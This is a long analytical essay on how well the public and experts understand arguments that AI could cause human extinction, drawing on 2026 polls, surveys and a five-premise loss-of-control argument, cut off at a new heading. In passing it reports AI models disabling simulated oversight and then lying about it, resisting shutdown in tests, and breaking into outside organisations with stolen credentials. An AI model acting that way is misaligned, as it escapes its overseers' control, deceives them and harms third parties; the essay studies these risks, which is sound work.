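# Public understanding of AI risk arguments and the durability of the political coalitions behind AI safety policy

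## The argument, its audiences and the meaning of support

The AI risk claim is that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The worry is about as old as the computer, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced forms of it. For decades its audience was small, mostly researchers, philosophers and later a few wealthy donors, and their field came to be called AI safety. By the end of 2026 the audience was very large. Majorities of Americans agree with the claim when pollsters put it to them, and senators repeat it on the Senate floor. Far fewer people can explain why it might be true. Laws take years to pass and longer to have an effect, so it matters whether agreement without understanding can hold a political coalition together for that long.

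### The loss-of-control argument

People with worked-out reasons for the claim mostly argue that humans could lose control of AI, meaning that AI systems themselves act against human interests and people cannot stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, limits the term "loss of control" to cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, which excludes a chatbot that merely misbehaves.

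Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument into six premises, while *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes do with three. Five are enough to show where people disagree:

1. Companies or governments will build AI systems that plan in pursuit of goals and outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion.
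2. Some of these systems will have goals that do not match what people want.
3. Some systems with such goals will seek power over people, because power helps with almost any goal.
4. They could gain decisive power, enough to override human opposition.
5. People will not manage to correct the problem in time.

Premise 1 has the most evidence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's Claude chatbot, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest problems in mathematics. AI companies also have a clear commercial incentive to go further.

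Premise 2 comes from the way developers make these systems, which is to reward outputs that score well rather than write in goals line by line. The score can be a poor measure of what the developers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were right, without making the answers right more often. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

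Premise 3 is more open to dispute. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that its defenders tend to conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The first claim does not imply the second, still less the third, which the argument for catastrophe requires. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. AI systems may have similar scruples. Thorstad told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the trials. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

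A model's good answer in a chat is weak evidence of how it will act, though. In laboratory tests that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about this. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. Such cases bear on premises 2 and 3 because the systems got around restrictions that people had set. But they fall far short of a bid for power over everyone, so they do not close the gap Thorstad points to between seeking some power and seeking all of it.

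On premises 4 and 5, Carlsmith compares an AI failure to a nuclear accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable AI system with the wrong goals would also work against the people trying to contain it. Some experts reply that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first. Early, limited failures, called warning shots, might also frighten people into acting while they still can. Regulation prompted by public alarm is one way a society corrects course, so whether premise 5 is true depends partly on politics.

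Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, which means that the probabilities multiply. In the five-premise version:

P(catastrophe) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Someone who gives every step of the argument a probability of 80% ends up at about 33% for the conclusion, while 50% for every step gives about 3%. Carlsmith's own estimate for catastrophe by 2070 was roughly 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later. All of these people, and someone at 90%, would say yes to a pollster who asked whether AI *could* destroy humanity. The pollster would therefore learn very little about how likely each person thinks the outcome is, let alone which steps persuaded them.

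### Misuse and everyday harms

Politicians seldom separate loss of control from two other kinds of worry, misuse and everyday harms. Misuse means a person using AI to do harm, such as attacking a computer network. The system may be doing exactly what its user wants, so this worry does not depend on premises 2 and 3. Everyday harms include job loss, deepfakes, damage to children and the strain that data centres put on their neighbours. The worry about job loss requires little more than part of premise 1, and job loss would probably be worse if AI systems reliably did what employers asked.

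These categories overlap somewhat. A person might deliberately instruct a system to escape control, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both intentional and accidental loss-of-control scenarios. People could also lose control gradually by handing over too many decisions, without any system seizing control. Campaigners often use this gradual scenario to connect job losses to loss of control.

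The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Retraining money may help a worker displaced by AI, but it does nothing about a system with the wrong goals. Limits on what an AI system may access or do without permission directly address loss of control but affect wages only indirectly. A broad halt to development would serve nearly every group, which helps explain its appeal as a shared demand. Groups that agree on a halt may disagree about narrower laws, which address only some of their concerns.

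### From expert outreach to mass politics

The audience for arguments about AI risk has changed. For about a decade, AI safety donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Many in the field deliberately avoided publicity because they feared it would set off the race they wanted to prevent. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) was part of the reason OpenAI was founded, according to Transformer's essay *The AI safety movement needs normies* (spring 2026).

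- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records.
- August 2025: Investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.
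- 16 September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put the argument to general readers in its bluntest form.
- March 2026: Somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people marched against the AI race in San Francisco.
- 10 April 2026: An attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman; the man whom police arrested had written about extinction risk.
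- 21 July to 18 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations, a run of incidents that KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists.
- Early September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligent AI and a pause on other advanced systems until a new federal regulator had set rules, as Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported.
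- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew more than 150 million views within days.
- 28 September 2026: OpenAI halted the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns.
- 3 November 2026: Americans voted in midterm elections; Leading the Future had claimed by the spring to have raised $140 million.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before any new model helps to build its successors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.
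- 2 December 2026: Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech that set extinction beside jobs, privacy and children.

Advocates disagreed about how to present the message to the public. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes one camp that favored moderation to preserve access to government and industry, and another that thought the public was tired of careful phrasing and would respond to a clear alarm. By April 2026, safety groups were paying YouTube and TikTok creators to spread the warning. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research nonprofit Palisade, told a room of these creators to drop the field's vocabulary because "No one will understand you."

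The argument's conclusion has mostly spread without its premises. The 2023 statement contains none of them. Coxon's most quoted line, in the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026), is that "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". This is testimony that they hold the belief, but it doesn't include their reasons.

### What it means for a voter to support AI safety

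Denise is an invented voter who manages a pharmacy in Michigan. In September 2026 a pollster asks her whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and she says yes. Her answer is an example of *acceptance*, which means agreeing with a claim when asked, whatever the reason.

Denise finds chatbots overrated and doubts that they will ever outdo the best scientists, so she does not hold premise 1. She believes that computers do what their owners tell them, so she rejects premises 2 and 3. She supposes that somebody would switch a computer off if it did go wrong, so she does not hold premises 4 and 5 either. She still accepts the conclusion, because she saw Coxon's post and thinks that people who build a thing ought to know whether it is dangerous.

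Denise isn't foolish to rely on Coxon's warning. Her own customers take their pills on much the same basis. The warning worked as an *elite cue*, a signal from a trusted figure that people adopt instead of working through the argument. But her belief depends on her trust in Coxon. Other experts call the danger implausible, and if Denise hears from them next month, she will have no reasoning of her own with which to judge their claims.

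For Denise, *understanding* the claim would mean being able to say why it might be true, tell a relevant argument from an irrelevant one, and judge which policies would help. Suppose a neighbour tells her that a data centre is draining the local water supply, and a cousin tells her that developers cannot reliably check what goals their systems have picked up. Both may be good reasons to be angry with AI companies, but only the cousin's is relevant to extinction. Denise is a clear case of *shallow uptake*, which is acceptance with little understanding.

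*Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about or votes on. Denise votes on insurance premiums and grocery prices, and she could take a course on AI, come to hold all five premises, and still vote on the same things. The *width* of support is how many people agree with the argument, and its *depth* is how well they understand it, how firmly they hold it and what they will do for it.

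*Durability* here means the ability of a coalition or law, rather than Denise's belief, to survive loss of attention, opposition, partial concessions and changes of government. Denise might forget the subject by 2028 while a law passed in 2027 lasts because an agency enforces it and companies have adapted. The coalition might also break up while she believes as firmly as ever, because its unions left after winning a retraining fund.

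### Two hypotheses about shallow support

One hypothesis is that shallow support collapses or gets diverted under pressure. Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) states it most fully. Leicht argues that the safety argument is too complicated to build a mass movement on, so organisers will have to draw on existing anger about jobs, inequality and technology companies. Members then commit to a vague idea and a specific demand. But the right demand keeps changing with the technology, and people who rallied behind a fixed limit on training compute will see any change to it as a betrayal. Progress is also hard to show, because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, whereas road safety campaigners could count deaths and move from seat belts to car design to speed limits. Leicht expects neighbouring causes with simpler stories to take over, and politicians to discover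 that they can satisfy the public demand for AI regulation with laws that do little for safety.

The opposite hypothesis is that mass support never rests on understanding, and that coalitions last, when they do, for other reasons, such as a common demand, organisation or allies with something at stake. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab credits the climate movement's coherence to a goal that its quarrelling parts share. The campaign group PauseAI US similarly accepts members with any reason for concern, provided they back its solutions. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer, of people who worry about jobs and surveillance, "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet." On this view, Denise is a typical coalition member.

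Neither side had measured much when it made its case, and several of the people arguing for a broad movement organise one for a living. Leicht's own examples also give some support to each side. In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, with 99 votes against it, and Leicht attributes this to popular feeling that owed little to the safety argument. The campaign to take Britain out of the European Union won with supporters who had many different reasons, because it asked for a single thing. Leicht argued in 2025 that AI safety had no comparable demand, and the Sanders and Casar bill came close to supplying one a year later. Stopping a bill or winning a yes-or-no vote may take no more than the support Denise can give. Shallow support looks most likely to fail at the harder work of drafting a definition of "advanced" AI and revising it every year as the systems change.

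## What people believe about AI risk and how much they understand

In the autumn of 2026, three sets of pollsters asked Americans whether AI might wipe out humanity, and got totals of 73%, 63% and 33%. They worded the question differently and drew the line between yes and no in different places, which probably explains the gap better than a forty-point shift in opinion within a few weeks. Whether "most Americans" accept the AI risk claim therefore depends on which question is used.

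### Why the totals differ

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac normally has live interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers, and usually reaches more than 1,000 people.

Politico published the 63% figure, which comes from an online survey of 2,064 adults by the London firm Public First. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Politico added the three together and wrote that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day", a line quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes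 the same people more precisely, as seeing at least a "moderate risk".

The lowest figure is from a poll that ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos conducted using Ipsos's standing online panel. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, respondents rated several possible consequences of AI's growth, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

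| Pollster | Date | Sample | What people judged | Answers in the total | Total | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% | 38% (very concerned) |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | Risk of AI destroying humanity | Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% | 37% (almost certain or significant) |
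| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | Autumn 2026 | US adults, online panel | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | High risk | 33% | 33% (high risk) |

"Concerned" is the easiest of these words to agree to. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so most people who buy fire insurance are concerned about fire even though they think one is unlikely. Quinnipiac's question also contains two hedges, "could" and "potentially". Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance can truthfully answer yes.

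In the Politico poll, by contrast, the word "could" comes from Politico's summary of the result, while respondents chose between levels of risk. Someone who thought extinction barely possible would probably have picked a level below "moderate" and not been counted in the 63%. But "moderate" is vague enough to cover both a 5% chance and a 40% chance, and it was the most common of the three answers that make up the 63%. Without it, the total falls to 37%.

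Calling extinction a "high risk" is a stronger claim than calling it a real danger. The poll also listed extinction alongside dangers that are easier to imagine. 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% of it eliminating many jobs. OpenAI had disclosed that summer that its own AI agents had hacked another company. Next to these dangers, extinction may have seemed remote even to people who would have called it a real danger if asked about it alone.

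A simple model shows how one population can produce all three totals. Suppose each person has some private probability *p* that AI will destroy humanity, and each question sets a threshold *t* above which people say yes. The total is then

S(t) = the share of people whose p is greater than t

and S(t) can only fall as t rises. If "somewhat concerned" sets a threshold of 1%, "moderate risk" one of 10% and "high risk" one of 30% (invented figures), the same people could supply 73%, 63% and 33% on the same afternoon. The last column of the table is roughly what the model would predict. When only the strongest answers count, the three polls land within five points of each other, at 38%, 37% and 33%. The match may be partly luck, since "very concerned" and "high risk" are different judgements, but it suggests that somewhere around a third of American adults took the danger very seriously that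 autumn and that another third thought it worth worrying about.

The share of AI researchers counted as concerned about AI risk would also depend on the wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, compares its results with a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A researcher who gave the median answer might well have told Quinnipiac that they were concerned, could have given either answer to Politico, and probably would not have told Ipsos that the risk was high.

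The model assumes that people have a probability in mind, and many probably do not. In November 2025, Android Central reported a Yahoo/YouGov poll in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI "will destroy humanity". About half a year later, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI-caused extinction likely. The samples differ, and "destroy humanity" can mean something looser than killing everyone, but such a large gap between two polls that both used the word "likely" suggests that many people made up their answers on the spot. Asking for a number does not solve this problem. At the Harvard event, the average probability before the talks began was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. That audience was self-selected and chose between ranges instead of writing down a figure.

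Some respondents may also answer a different question from the one they were asked. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called it a bad reason. It is more likely that the 23% meant the danger is not real, or lost track of the negative in "reason not to develop", than that they were unconcerned about extinction.

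All three 2026 polls followed a burst of publicity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days before Politico's fieldwork began. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Many respondents had therefore just heard experts say that the danger was serious.

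None of the three polls asked about permanent disempowerment, the other half of the AI risk claim. The ABC poll came closest. In it, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, almost twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. But a respondent could agree while thinking of people who can no longer write a letter unaided. That is very different from AI systems taking power, although a philosopher worried about gradual loss of control might think such dependence could be how it starts.

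### Fear of users and fear of machines

People who agree that AI threatens humanity may still disagree about who or what would do the harm. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would do harm.

The majority fears misuse. Someone who imagines a terrorist with an AI-designed virus counts toward the 73% just as much as someone who has read Carlsmith. The first person might even reject the loss-of-control argument because they think the danger is that AI obeys its users so well. So an advocate who cites the 73% as support for controlling AI systems is counting many who worry more about the people using them.

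But the 33% understates how many people fear that AI will act on its own to harm people, because Quinnipiac made respondents choose between that fear and fear of human misuse. Many people have both fears but worry more about misuse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, taken from 16 to 18 September, that let respondents express both. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

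Survey questions about "control" are hard to interpret because people can mean different things by the word. In October 2026, about eight in ten adults told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. An AI safety researcher and a patient would both call human control important, but the researcher means that people can correct or stop a system that has goals of its own, while the patient may mean that a doctor makes the diagnosis.

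Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who responded to the poll, had several of these worries at once. Theusch told the AP that the main concern was jobs, including Theusch's own, and described a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. Theusch then brought up *The Terminator*, explaining that "People relate to that", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Theusch could describe in detail how AI might replace truck drivers, but cited only a film when it came to extinction.

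### Reasons in people's own words

Closed questions about extinction mention the risk before respondents can raise it themselves. For *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies instead asked 1,087 adults open questions about AI between 23 March and 3 April 2026, recorded their spoken answers and sorted the transcripts. The most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss, and damage to truth from misinformation and deepfakes. A few people said that even the companies building AI did not seem to be in control of it, which is about as close as the published findings come to the loss-of-control argument.

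These interviews took place before the disclosures and resignations of the summer and autumn, so extinction would probably come up more often now. Even so, Slingshot's results roughly indicate how much of the later polling reflects ideas people already had and how much reflects ideas the pollster supplied. Opinions also shifted with the level of detail. People leaned against the use of AI in war when the question was general, but when Slingshot described AI processing targeting data in Iran, the largest group supported it because they distinguished a tool that analyses from one that decides.

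The best evidence on people's reasons for their views about extinction risk is from 2023, when the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans about a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had just published. In the first survey, 59% agreed that mitigating extinction risk from AI should be a global priority and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed by reason. The frequencies below are from *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, and one comment could count under several reasons. The last column links the reasons to the five premises of the loss-of-control argument.

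| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Part of the argument in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | None; the objection is about priorities |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | The conclusion, often without a reason |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Premise 1, on capability |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | Premises 2, 3 and 5 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | None directly |
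| AI is not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough | 5.0% | Premise 1, or a belief about feelings |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | None; the objection is to where the belief came from |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | Premise 4, on gaining power |

The four reasons that concern a premise account for at most 36% of dissenters, and less if some comments had more than one of those codes. The rest of the dissenters mostly said that climate change or nuclear war was worse, or that extinction would not happen. Many of them did not deny that AI could be dangerous, and Rethink Priorities notes that some might still have supported action against it.

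Some of the objections were good. One respondent admitted to not fully understanding AI and asked why nobody could simply shut off the computer. This is a question about premise 5, and anyone who believes the AI risk claim because of the arguments for it should be able to answer it. Other objections relied on the limits of the technology at the time, and they weaken as it improves. One person had trouble getting Siri to take down text messages and concluded that dangerous AI was not close. That person may well have changed their mind by 2026, after hearing what newer systems can do, without ever learning why a capable system might have the wrong goals.

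The comments of people who agreed would bear more directly on shallow uptake, but Rethink Priorities did not code them. It found them less informative because many only repeated the claim, as in "It has a lot of risk potential, so it should be taken seriously". That is an informal impression, not a count, but the decision not to code these comments suggests that supporters offered little argument.

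### Visible failures and imagined minds

The loss-of-control argument starts with how developers make AI systems. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is the part of AI that ordinary users know least about. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot, based on publicly reported incidents. In one, a user preparing a trivia night asks for African countries that begin with K, and in another, a user wants nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. Each scenario illustrates at least one of 12 types of failure, and eight specialists checked which type it showed. The researchers then randomly assigned 960 Americans to the scenarios to see which failures people were aware of and what risks they associated with them.

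Participants readily recognised failures in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts. They often missed failures that begin earlier, with developers' choices about design and release, such as how a company collects and uses data. The researchers conclude that people can use these tools competently without knowing about the harmful ways in which companies develop them.

None of this tested loss of control, and careless data collection is a different problem from a system that learns the wrong goal. But someone who has never thought about training has no obvious way to arrive at premise 2. They know that chatbots make mistakes, and the natural remedies are to check the answer or wait for a better version. But premise 2 is that a better version could be more dangerous because it would pursue the wrong goal more skilfully, which people wouldn't guess from using a clumsy chatbot.

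When people imagine an AI system with aims of its own, they tend to think it has feelings too. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 2,702 participants in total, that tried to separate autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience, the capacity to feel. Participants read about a fictional assistant called Corion. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on, and one day stopped its calculations to read about the wind. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came through the room. Other participants read about a Corion without these abilities.

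Across the four experiments, autonomy raised people's sense that AI is a threat more than sentience did, and the effect of sentience was inconsistent. This is an encouraging sign that people grasp the argument, since a system needs goals and freedom of action to seize power but does not need feelings. The effect of autonomy was small, though. In the first experiment, reading about an autonomous Corion raised agreement that AI may be harmful by about half a point on a seven-point scale and had no measurable effect on support for bans on advanced AI.

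People also conflated sentience with autonomy. In the first experiment, describing Corion as autonomous raised its perceived sentience by about 30 points out of 100. In the second, participants read only that Corion had feelings, and their rating of its autonomy rose by about 37 points. Some of the people who rejected the 2023 statement reasoned that because computers have no emotions, they have no motive to take over. But a program doesn't need emotions to act against someone, as a chess program does when it takes an opponent's queen. Others may come to fear AI because a chatbot seems to have feelings, and so accept the risk argument for a reason it doesn't use.

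### Sixteen worries that move together

*What concerns people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, shows that people who worry about one risk from AI generally worry about the others too. If people reasoned their way to particular worries, we would expect different people to have different ones. Someone who thinks AI is mostly overpriced autocomplete has good reason to dislike the junk articles it produces but little reason to fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities in every domain. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years might find junk articles trivial by comparison.

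In October 2025, 403 Americans in the study rated their concern about 16 things, from 0 for "not at all" to 4 for "extremely". The list included deepfakes, job loss, plagiarism, autonomous weapons, superintelligence and the possibility that AI itself suffers. All 120 pairs of worries were positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means two worries are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step.

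Factor analysis is a way of asking whether a few hidden variables could account for a pattern like that. Here a single factor accounted for about half of the variance in the answers, far more than any other. The two results are close to being the same result. If every pair of 16 items had the same correlation r, the largest factor would have a share of

(1 + 15r) / 16

which for r = 0.48 is 51%. If the worries had been unrelated, it would have been about 6%. So the best single predictor of how much someone fears superintelligence may be how much they dislike everything else about AI. The CBS pollsters noticed something similar a year later: people who expected AI to take jobs were also gloomier about it in other respects.

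People's answers could correlate for three reasons. The most obvious is that people have a general attitude to AI that shapes their answers to particular questions. In that case, many people accept the AI risk claim because it is one more bad thing about a technology they already distrust. The second is that some people choose high numbers on any scale, which makes all their answers correlate because every question here ran in the same direction. The third is that people may have one good reason for many worries. If AI is about to become extremely capable (premise 1), then job loss, surveillance, autonomous weapons and superintelligence all become more pressing at once. Factor analysis cannot distinguish a shared reason like this from a general attitude to AI.

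Worry about junk content correlated positively with all the other worries, including superintelligence, even though it has little to do with extreme capability. This is the best evidence that a general mood about AI underlies the separate worries. But the general factor accounts for only half of the variance, and people worried clearly more about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control than about most of the other dangers. Superintelligence came 13th of 16, ahead of only junk content, romantic relationships with AI and AI suffering. The order of neighbouring items is uncertain in a sample of 403, and the study predates the incidents of 2026, but nothing in it suggests that extinction was the main source of the public's unease.

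The list also left out data centres, which later became one of the largest sources of opposition to AI. Talking Points Memo argues that fear of extinction and hostility to data centres are separate forms of opposition that happen to have the same target. If so, the single factor might look weaker in a study that included local grievances about water, noise and electricity bills.

The study also included a small experiment in which about half of the participants saw a one-sentence definition of each danger, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the description included a short version of premise 3: a system with the goal of making as much money as possible would try to prevent anyone from stopping it, because being stopped would cost it money. Average concern over all 16 worries was 0.14 points higher on the five-point scale among those who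 read the longer descriptions, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. Travis M. suggests that people may already have had settled views. The result would be the same if their concern came from a general attitude rather than from specific reasons, since reading more reasons would then change little.

### Measuring knowledge

No published survey appears to have directly tested whether the public understands the argument for AI risk. Pollsters often ask what people think of AI, but they seldom ask people to explain why it might be dangerous. The research group AI Impacts has measured how persuasive people find particular arguments, but people can find an argument persuasive the first time they read it.

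The nearest thing to a knowledge test is in the Bryson Gillette survey. Future of Life Institute (2025) used its results to argue that Americans want strong regulation, so the sponsor had an interest in the outcome. The questionnaire listed 16 abilities and asked when AI would have each of them, with answers from "already can" to "never". Bryson Gillette then counted the correct answers:

- 24% of adults got 12 to 16 right, which the firm called high knowledge.
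- 61% got 8 to 11 right.
- 15% got 7 or fewer.

Many people knew that AI can recommend films and translate text, and many knew that it cannot feel genuine emotion or run a successful company. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. These last two abilities matter most to the loss-of-control argument because they affect whether people would notice a problem in time and be able to correct it.

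High scorers were much more worried than low scorers. Of the high scorers, 79% called potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 65% of the middle group and 48% of low scorers. The figures for AI becoming impossible to control were 77%, 66% and 52%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people feared AI because they didn't know what it can do.

The scoring may have produced some of this gap. A suspicious person who believes that AI can already do nearly anything will answer the questions about deception and shutdown correctly and be placed in the high-scoring group. The same suspicion would make them worry about extinction. High scorers were also older, better educated and keener on some of the benefits. Among them, 91% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers. People who follow the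 subject may have firmer opinions about all of it, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For superhuman AI, the two groups differed by 31 points on extinction and only 10 on solving major scientific problems.

Self-rated knowledge gives different results from tested knowledge. In the Clearer Thinking study, it had no detectable relation to concern (rank correlation −0.06). In the Bryson Gillette survey, people who called their own knowledge advanced or expert were among the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 46%, compared with 39% of those who scored low on the test. The people who say they know a lot about AI are, to a considerable extent, different from those who do well on questions about it. Studies that rely on self-ratings may therefore have missed a connection between knowledge and worry, or measured confidence rather than knowledge.

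Someone could answer all 16 questions correctly without understanding the arguments for AI risk. A person can learn from a headline that AI models have resisted shutdown in tests and still not know why a model would do that without being told to. Denise, the pharmacy manager who accepts the AI risk claim on Coxon's word, could get a perfect score but be unable to answer a neighbour who asks why the machines would turn on us.

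A direct test based on the definition of understanding could ask people to explain in a sentence or two how AI might come to threaten humanity, and then to pick out from a list the facts and policies that bear on that danger. It should not give credit for agreement, because it would then only measure acceptance again. David Thorstad should get full marks even though he doubts that the argument succeeds, and someone who is frightened but cannot explain why should not.

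### How much specialists know

Specialists in AI often do not know the argument well either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. The survey asked about *instrumental convergence*, the technical name for the idea behind premise 3, that agents with very different goals will tend to want some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, rising to 70% among academics. Field's abstract says that 21% had "heard of" the term, which understates the share, because others had heard of it but knew little more.

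A third of the experts had the same low familiarity with the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values reliably. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

The true figures for the profession may be worse. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied, and those already interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to, and they raised the average.

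People can know an idea without knowing its name, though. Field also asked about *empirical risk minimisation*, the textbook name for fitting a model so that it makes as few errors as possible on its training data. Most people in machine learning do some version of this for a living, but 43% reported little or no familiarity with the term. Likewise, 51% of the experts agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so many of them held something like the conclusion of instrumental convergence without knowing its name. The survey cannot show whether they had worked out a reason for it or absorbed it from films.

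The experts who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field takes this as a sign that much expert scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to read it. The overall connection was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view.

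Wording affected the experts' answers much as it affects the public's. In Field's survey, 77% of experts agreed that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and gets too much of it, but a journalist could report either figure alone as what experts believe.

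Experts are still better placed than the public to understand these arguments. An expert who has never heard of instrumental convergence knows how training works and could probably follow the argument in an afternoon, while Denise would need to learn a good deal more first. But some experts who dismiss the danger have not read the case for it, and Denise cannot tell which ones.

Field also gave each expert one of four short texts to read: three warnings about advanced technology and an ordinary magazine article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

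## How people come to accept the claim

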